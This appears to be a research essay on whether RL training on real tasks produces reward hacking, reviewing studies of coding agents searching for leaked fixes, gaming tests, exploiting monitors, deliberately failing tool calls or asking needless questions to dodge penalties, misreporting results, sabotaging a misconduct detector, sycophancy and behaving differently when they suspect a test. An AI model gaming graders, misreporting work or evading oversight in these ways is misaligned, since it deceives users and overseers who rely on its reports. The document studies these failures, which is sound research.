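In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether newer models take shortcuts on 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui blocked the network and removed every later version of the code so that models could not find the answer, then counted how often they tried. Nearly every model did. Agents typically began honestly, but when they got stuck they searched the project's history for a later fix, then its internal storage, then the rest of the disk. Attempts were more common on harder tasks, and there were none on two of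 the simplest: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label for an image format.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged commands came in a task about a faulty build process, and Gui accepts that inspecting installed software is part of that task. Gui did not test any GPT models.

Gui believes that the models learned these searches from training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but Gui did not compare any model before and after training, and other explanations are possible. Harder tasks take longer, which gives an agent more chances to run a suspicious command. The agents could also do no more than read files, so they could not make progress by testing a repair. Some of the flagged commands, such as listing the installed system libraries, are common in honest work. An agent that looks for the answer may also still be able to do the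 task. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that a fix existed, tried to download it, failed, and then worked out a repair from the code.

### How training makes a rare shortcut common

When a task is hard, few honest attempts pass, so a rare shortcut makes up a larger share of what training reinforces. If one attempt in 100 passes by a shortcut and 60 others pass honestly, the shortcut is 1.6% of the passing attempts. If only two others pass honestly, it is a third. If the tests are wrong and honest attempts can't pass, training reinforces only the shortcut.

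*Countdown-Code* (2026) followed three small models through training that allowed shortcuts, first imitating worked examples and then RL. After each stage, the researchers measured how often the models cheated on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated on 4% of them before training and 41% after both stages, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3% to 38%. Qwen3-8B still cheated on only 3% after imitation but reached 17% after RL, so RL seems to have produced most of its increase. According to Zhao and colleagues, cheating in 1% of the imitated examples was enough to prime the models to cheat much more during RL.

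Thaman's figures for two DeepSeek models are weaker evidence about RL. The models share a design and the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, which was trained with RL and no imitation stage. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to RL, but the models' later training differed in more than RL, and Thaman claims only an association. Among the models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those that rely more on RL for reasoning also took shortcuts more often. But Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were also trained partly with RL and took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, so other parts of a model's training can evidently suppress the habit.

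Shortcuts do not always spread through a model's behaviour so easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit and found it unexpectedly hard to produce cheating with RL. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless instructed to look for exploits. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, when trained on examples of cheating, carried the cheating over to new problems much more readily. The Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* had already imitated some cheating before RL began, which may explain why they learned it faster.

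How much damage this does in practice depends on how often real training sets reward bad work. Rajan audited the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model that learned to repair code by imitating 5,016 attempts, nearly all of which had produced a repair that passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 of the repairs beside the reference repairs. In 19.4% of cases, the two gave different answers on an input that the fault report describes. Many of the differences were harmless, such as results in a different order, and in 15 cases the model's repair followed the report more closely than the reference did. Two language models reviewed the differences, and no person checked their verdicts. One judged 6.9% of the 873 repairs to be wrong. Combining the two reviews gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on the method.

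The same method found wrong repairs in 5.4% of the sampled attempts in R2E-Gym, another public training set, and in 2.3% of a sample from a newer Nvidia set. Few of these were elaborate tricks. Of the nine in the Nvidia sample, seven fixed only part of the fault or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so an agent could ignore the fault report and still earn the full reward.

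By these figures, most of the work that such training reinforces is sound, which supports the optimistic side. Rajan also cites an experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed a model's performance on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. That result concerns the model's skill, though, and a small amount of rewarded cheating could still affect its conduct.

### Does cheating on tests lead to other misconduct?

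In 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaves elsewhere. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to follow safety rules, though nobody had trained or told it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

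The study shows that misconduct can spread this way, but because the researchers supplied the hints, it does not show how often this happens when a model discovers a shortcut by itself. After further training on human ratings, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work, which a user who had only chatted with it would not expect.

Changing the instructions during training worked better. Other misconduct fell sharply when the instructions allowed cheating, and was far more common when they strictly forbade it. The theory is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to associate cheating with deceit and sabotage, while a model with permission to cheat does not. Anthropic calls giving this permission "inoculation prompting" and says it already uses the technique.

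Later work suggests that the permission has to be explicit. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used RL on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The documents did not stop misconduct from spreading. Teaching values in advance may not prevent the cheating itself either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave an open model from OpenAI character training, which is meant to instil stable values, and the model still learned to cheat when RL rewarded it.

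Inoculation may also do more to limit the spread of misconduct than to prevent cheating. *Steering RL Training* compared several remedies and found that inoculation gave only modest protection against learning to cheat, with results that varied widely between runs. Penalising attempts that a monitor flagged worked better than leaving them out of training, but when the monitor was inaccurate, penalising did more harm to the model's programming ability. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor, which now served as another grader.

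### Can repairs keep pace with stronger models?

Those who think training on real tasks is benign can argue that developers can fix each shortcut they find, so that the next round of training rewards only better work. Thaman found that protecting the scoring files, checking each step and limiting what the agent could read lowered the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the shortcuts had not been necessary for success.

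Developers can also look for weaknesses before training starts. Bercovich recommends telling agents to cheat and studying the attempts that succeed. An audit that grew out of this approach found that agents could game more than 15% of the tasks in five public benchmarks of command-line work. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar search of a model's training environments. An agent assigned to look for exploits found many that had not appeared in training. The developers closed them and repeated the search until the agent found no more. They had also trained the model on examples intended to discourage cheating. Even so, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from the same family, tried to find leaked answers on several tasks when Gui tested it. Closing exploits stops training from rewarding cheating, but a model that has already learned to cheat may continue to do so.

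A search that finds nothing is also evidence only about the agent that searched. Rajan had two generations of Claude attack the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with part of the reference repair visible to both. Claude Sonnet 4 got the tests to accept a repair that behaved differently from the reference in 22.4% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8% with the same tests. A different repair may still be valid, so Rajan also calculated the share using only differences on inputs that the fault report describes. By that stricter standard, it was 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Without seeing the reference, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in 32.0% of tasks by the broader standard, which may be closer to what a model could find during training.

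Stronger models could also fix the graders, but their fixes need checking. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct repair. In one trial, a model judge rated seven of eight weak tasks as fixed by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. The process worked much better once Rajan accepted a new test only if the reference repair passed it and the wrong repair failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. However, these wrong repairs were already known, and a test that blocks one may not block others.

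More thorough tests can show an agent what its work is missing, but they help only if the agent can fix it. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent couldn't satisfy so many demands at once.

Some repaired graders remain weak. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then found a shortcut in 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the new version. Other graders were much harder to exploit. The same model found a shortcut in only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents produce results such as fitted parameters and proofs, an agent with up to an hour per task failed to cheat successfully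 on any of the 61 tasks it finished.

That result is encouraging, but RL makes many more attempts than an audit. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular shortcut. An audit that attempts each of 61 tasks once has a 94% chance of missing it. A training run that attempts each task 64 times makes 3,904 attempts and finds the shortcut about four times on average. Rajan's attacker was looking for weaknesses, so each of its attempts was more thorough than an ordinary training attempt, but training rewards any attempt that happens to find one.

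Models also leave many available shortcuts unused. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger programming tasks, Sonnet 5.5 found shortcuts in 9 of 112 tasks when asked to attack them. Among 1,344 passing solutions that five leading models submitted in normal runs, Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The 0.9% figure is a lower bound, and the true rate is disputed. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing solutions it examined on DeepSWE, using other models and a different standard of proof.

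If graders can't be made perfect, developers can try to train models not to exploit them. The system cards that developers publish with new models give some evidence of progress. *Reward Hacking* (2026), a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of cheating on impossible tasks:

| Tasks | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
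| Programming | No warning against cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Warning against cheating | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No warning against cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Warning against cheating | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview was a more capable model and cheated less in all four conditions, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. But it still cheated on a fifth of the impossible programming problems after a warning.

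OpenAI's models have not improved steadily. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then reports results from a new test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test measures overreach in general, and cheating a grader is only one form of it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated.

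## Do gains on tested tasks carry over to deployed work?

An honest agent with a sound grader can still disappoint its users if the work it meets after training differs from the work it practised. When an agent repairs the Django username fault in a benchmark, it works alone on a private copy of the library, from a description that people have checked for clarity, and gets a score within minutes. The job of maintaining Django differs in at least five ways:

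- Instructions: benchmark makers usually discard unclear tasks, whereas a user may send two vague sentences and expect the agent to work out the rest or ask.
- Attempts: a benchmark usually accepts one submission, but a programmer can read a reviewer's objections and try again.
- Colleagues: nobody else is changing the test copy, so the agent never has to fit its work around other people's or follow their habits.
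- Maintenance: the test copy has no future after scoring. Django's maintainers have to live with a repair for years, and a clumsy one makes the next repair harder.
- Timing: training needs a score soon after each attempt, but some faults come to light only months later.

Allowing only one attempt makes the test harder than the job, but the other differences between them mostly make the test easier. A benchmark score can therefore underestimate or overestimate how much useful work a model will do.

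### Would maintainers accept the repairs?

In March 2026, METR compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. These three libraries account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but 31 that had failed were included to check whether the tests reject good work, which they rarely did. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, meaning accept it into the library, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

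Reviewers are inconsistent, and a strict reviewer lowers any author's acceptance rate. To adjust for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human repairs, all of which had been merged at the time. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were accepted on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and the scores again came out at about half.

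METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in the difference because they leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 human repairs, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%. The difference would remain across that range, at roughly 17 to 30 points.

Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change didn't fix the reported fault, it broke other code, or it was badly written or ignored the library's conventions. The first two are failures of the grader, since the tests should have caught them. The tests didn't check style, but models can still improve on it. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker there than Anthropic's models.

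Each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems, and does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the faults were old, the usual automatic checks were missing, and a maintainer might have recognised some of the human repairs. The study offers only weak evidence on trends. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best of their time, and it was reversed in scikit-learn.

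Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with models from 2026, which are much stronger. Two newer benchmarks set similar standards. Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether a model can do difficult programming to the standards of production code, meaning code that a business relies on. According to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode's hardest tasks, against 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best system, Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%, though there were only ten tasks. These scores show that demanding work is still difficult for models but that they are improving at it quickly. They don't show how often a maintainer would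 reject changes that pass the tests, because neither benchmark includes a second assessment of the same work.

Any repeat of METR's study would also have to account for a change in how maintainers review code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its starting level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The drop may be due to better code, longer changes or tired reviewers. In any case, a change merged in 2026 has probably had less scrutiny than one merged in 2024, which could partly explain a rising acceptance rate.

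### How much of the extra code reaches users?

Workplace studies offer a different kind of evidence because they observe people with real colleagues, customers and deadlines. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where much of the world's open-source software is written. They used Microsoft's internal data to find when each developer started using three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. They matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because a non-adopter at the time might have been using AI privately.

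The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool. A commit is a saved set of related edits, a pull request is a proposed change ready for review, and a release is a numbered version of the software for people to use.

| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = no change) | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | Whether anyone needs the lines |
| Files touched | 3.9 | Whether the edits are improvements |
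| Commits | 2.8 | Whether the edits add up to a finished change |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | Whether the changes are any good |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | Whether the projects get finished |
| Releases | 1.3 | Whether anyone uses the release |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The last gap in the table, whether anyone uses the software, may matter most for a claim about consequential work. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in new apps' total use during their first three months. A growing share of new apps never reached even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data are not enough to tell which.

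Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to weak links. People still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide whether to release it, and AI has sped up these steps much less than writing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it, where 0 would mean that more of one can't make up for less of the other at all. For illustration, suppose that finished software depends equally on code c and human effort h, with output (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3), which has an elasticity of 0.25. If c and h are both 1, output is 1. Raising only c to 2.8 raises output to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26. Doubling both code and human effort would double output.

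These data are good but observational, and a developer may adopt a new tool just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues required the matched developers to be similarly active on the day of adoption and ran the same analysis on tools without AI as a check. The data mostly cover public projects, which leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers that missing part. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that was later reverted, or undone, did not rise. On the face of it, this is the best workplace evidence for the optimistic side, because output doubled with no visible loss of quality.

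The revert rate counts only faults that somebody notices, traces to a particular change and fixes by undoing it. It misses faults that programmers fix with a further change, and code that works but becomes hard to maintain. People at the company were also reviewing changes less closely. Pull requests had grown faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Approvals without any comment roughly doubled. If fewer people examine the changes, they may notice fewer faults, so the revert rate could stay steady even as code quality declines.

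The number of pull requests is also a weak measure because management had told everyone to raise it. A developer can meet such a target by doing twice as much work or by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. This is Goodhart's law, here applied to human developers. The results for public projects suggest that the company's customers got more useful software, but not twice as much.

### Results on paid and professional work

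Programming has unusually good tests. In most other occupations, benchmark makers have to rely on people or models to judge a finished document, and the judges' verdicts depend heavily on how the benchmark makers set up the work.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, compares a model's work with that of a human expert on the same assignment. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reports scores of 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. A year later, companies still have not handed over most of this work to models, which suggests that GDPval does not measure readiness for employment.

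The gains didn't carry over, partly because of how OpenAI's GDPval test is set up. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* relays a criticism from the research firm SemiAnalysis that each GDPval prompt contains every detail the model needs, whereas gathering those details is a large part of a real job. SemiAnalysis also notes that the human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a sample of the tasks. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The new test isn't public, so outsiders can't check how meaningful the gain is.

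On the Remote Labor Index, where people compare an AI's freelance projects with a human's, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the 240 projects to an acceptable standard, and the best agent of that period completed 2.5%. The same model matched or beat experts on 38.8% of GDPval tasks. The two benchmarks cover different work, and comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap, but the gap is a reason not to read either score as the share of paid work that AI can do. These figures are now old. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) singles out the index as one of Claude Fable 5.2's largest gains, and considers that gain enough on its own to show that the model can do things no earlier model could.

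In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results with the same checklist it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece they produced if a person had submitted it.

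Some of the failures were in judgement rather than technical skill. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, which is also the easiest to turn into training tasks.

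In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the two newest models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. However, Epoch's results slightly understate what models can do for it, because a test that drops each task once an AI can do it keeps only the tasks AI can't do. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

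Partial credit also makes it hard to tell how close a model is to being useful. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, a model meets each one independently with the same probability, and the client accepts the work only if it meets all ten. A model that meets 65% of the requirements on average produces acceptable work about 1% of the time. A model that meets 90% does so 35% of the time, and one that meets 99% does so 90% of the time. Most of the practical value comes from gains near the top of the scale, after many points of progress that clients would not notice.

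AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take weeks, built from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable documents, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining several sources. A busy manager is more likely to overlook the stronger models' errors.

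GDPx, which SemiAnalysis published in November 2026 in response to GDPval, gives a model up to eight hours in a simulated workplace. In one finance task, the model has to find the facts of a company takeover in about 2,000 files. At launch, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose fields where they expect the most capable AI to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and left out others, such as government and real estate. The GDPx score, like GDPval's, is therefore not an average over the economy. To measure how much the missing context matters, researchers would have to give models the same assignment twice, once with every fact in the prompt and once with the facts scattered through the files.

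Users can also dislike a model that does well on all these tests. GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on GDPx later in November, but the software company Every reported that nobody on its team who tried the model on the company's writing, design and programming switched back to it. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes this along with many other users' reactions, which were mostly negative except among people with very hard technical problems. Mowshowitz thinks the model is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted. If Mowshowitz is right about the cause, the problem comes from optimizing against a grader, not from a lack of ability. Users' remarks are weak evidence, since annoyed people write more, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the company had more to do to make the models pleasant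 to work with.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

Developers could try to close these gaps by making training environments more like workplaces, with vague requests, scattered files and colleagues who object. But an environment can match a workplace in every way that matters to the work and still contain a clue that it is artificial, such as a company with no internet presence. A model that detects the clue may behave differently.

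An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly distort a test's result. Suppose an agent that buys supplies lies to suppliers in 10% of the runs it believes are real and 1% of the runs it believes are tests. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 10% of real runs, it will lie in 1.9% of test runs and 9.1% of real runs. More test runs won't reveal the higher rate, because they only make the estimate of 1.9% more precise.

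Reinforcement learning changes how a model behaves in the situations it meets during training. If the model recognises those situations as exercises, it may learn to be honest or thorough only in exercises. No one could tell this from its scores.

Recent models show clear signs of recognizing when they are being tested, as Anthropic reported of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI of GPT-6 Astra. Counting how often models say they suspect a test has limited value, because a model may suspect one without saying so, or say so without changing its behavior.

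The suspicion seems to have changed how Fable 5.2 worked on Vending-Bench, where it scored poorly. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Andon Labs adds that the model knew Andon Labs publishes its findings of misconduct, and suspected that some of the businesses it dealt with were fake. It paid 40% more for its stock than other models did. Andon Labs believes caution explains part of the low score, along with weak bargaining and memory problems. The model might therefore run a real shop better than its score suggests, or it might be just as cautious there.

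Several of the people Mowshowitz quotes reply that the model was right. Under its instructions, only its bank balance counts, but Andon Labs also examines and publishes its conduct, so the balance isn't the only measure. In their view, years of tests with hidden purposes have taught models to distrust anything that looks like a test. This criticism matters to the case for training on consequential tasks, which rests partly on developers being able to ask for exactly what they want without tricks. If developers add hidden checks for conduct that a bank balance doesn't measure, they give a capable model a reason to look for those checks.

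Using real work is the natural way to keep a model from detecting that its situation is artificial. Tasks from a company's private code, like those of Specific Labs, are presumably harder to tell from deployment than a simulated vending machine with engineered bankruptcies. But a snapshot of real code has no users waiting for it, and a model might notice that nobody answers its questions.

### A flaw in the training or a delay in the workplace?

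One possible explanation is that training taught the models to satisfy quick graders on clear, self-contained tasks, so they fall short when a job demands something else. The other is that the models have learned to do useful work, but companies and customers haven't adjusted yet. Companies still have review procedures from when people wrote all the code, and customers need time to find new software.

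Human review may hold back the extra code because companies are slow to change their habits or because the code needs the review, and the release figures fit both explanations. At the company that ordered a doubling, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, even after the researchers adjusted for the author and the size of the change. They also drew about 9% more human comments. This suggests that reviewers found more to question in them, though reviewers may also trust AI less.

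Evidence that separates the readings has to keep either the workplace or the model fixed. Epoch's tests come close to keeping the workplace fixed. A model that submits a cluttered chart, misreads its own experiment or misses the facts in a pile of emails has failed regardless of how fast Epoch reorganises itself. The same is true of the code changes in METR's study that passed the tests without fixing the fault. These are shortfalls in the models, but training on real tasks did not necessarily cause them. A model without that training might have done worse, and none of these studies compares a model's deployed work before and after that training.

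The argument that gains are delayed rests on what happens when people change the work around a model. The company in the 802-developer study moved much of its reviewing to AI within months, and its output rose with no increase in the share of reverts. Epoch handed its chart-making to a model once one was good enough. METR's agents would probably have had more changes accepted if they could have answered the maintainers' comments, as any new contributor can. Earlier AI tools also raised releases, but by less. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised them by 10% and that agents working alongside a developer raised them by 20%.

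Both readings are probably right about part of the gap. Delay explains more of it in software, where much of the AI's output is usable after review, while flaws in the models explain more of it in open-ended office work, where a nearly finished document may save its reader little time. On either reading, gains on tested tasks partly carry over to deployed work, but the shortfall is too large and varies too much to infer the value of deployed work from a benchmark score.

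More of the same training would have different effects under the two readings. If the problem is delay, further gains on today's tasks will become useful as companies adapt. If the problem is what the graders reward, further training will raise scores faster than it raises the value of the work. METR's estimate that acceptance is rising more slowly than automated scores supports the second reading, but it is too fragile to be strong evidence. Repeating that study with the models of late 2026, and letting the agents respond to reviewers, would be a fairly cheap way to test which reading is right.

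## Does training on the reactions of real users close the gap?

Training a model on its work for real users can remove much of the difference between training and deployment, because the model is trained on requests people actually make, under the conditions in which they use it. This is the closest existing test of the claim that training on consequential tasks is benign. If this training still goes wrong, unrealistic tasks are unlikely to be the cause.

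The best-documented case is Composer, the coding agent in Cursor's editor. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor trained Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that the user is the hardest part to simulate, because a model playing the user makes its own errors. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says Composer can also sometimes work out that its environment is fake.

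### A new version every five hours

Live training of Composer repeats a cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users and records how they respond to its work.
2. Software converts these interactions, which contain billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), into rewards.
3. Cursor uses these rewards to update the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its own tests, including a benchmark of its engineers' tasks, to check that nothing has become much worse.
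5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of RL updates a model using its own attempts, and once the weights change, the old attempts show only what an earlier version would have done. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would make a behaviour more likely to go past the point where it helps.

Cursor hasn't published Composer's full reward, but it has explained a simpler one for Tab, the first product on which it used live training. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p −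 0.25. The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions, which is a real improvement.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. All three changes are improvements, but Cursor is describing its own product and doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error.

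*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a similar test at Microsoft, in which a new model and changes to the editor cut dismissed suggestions by 10.06% per user. Even this larger reduction was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures at once. In another comparison, Microsoft cut dismissals by 22.4% without changing the model, by not showing users suggestions they had already ignored. Because users react to the whole product, fewer dismissals don't necessarily mean a better model.

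Cursor's measures are also proxies. An edit may stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has read it. A user may send no complaint because the agent succeeded or because the user gave up and did the work by hand.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer found two shortcuts during live training. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received a negative reward for a failed attempt but none for a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

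The second shortcut was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question scores higher even if the request is clear. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

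Tab's reward for doing nothing is also 0, but Cursor wants that incentive in Tab because a programmer who gets no suggestion simply carries on typing. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a needless question has to do extra work, so the same incentive can be a fault in a product that makes edits on request.

These requests came from real users who wanted the work done, so the tasks were as consequential as ordinary programming tasks can be. But Composer's reward was still based on traces of users' behaviour and Cursor's rules for interpreting them. Live training made the tasks and conditions more realistic without making the reward an accurate measure of what users wanted.

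### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also contributed. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

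Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B test results are good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused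 too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

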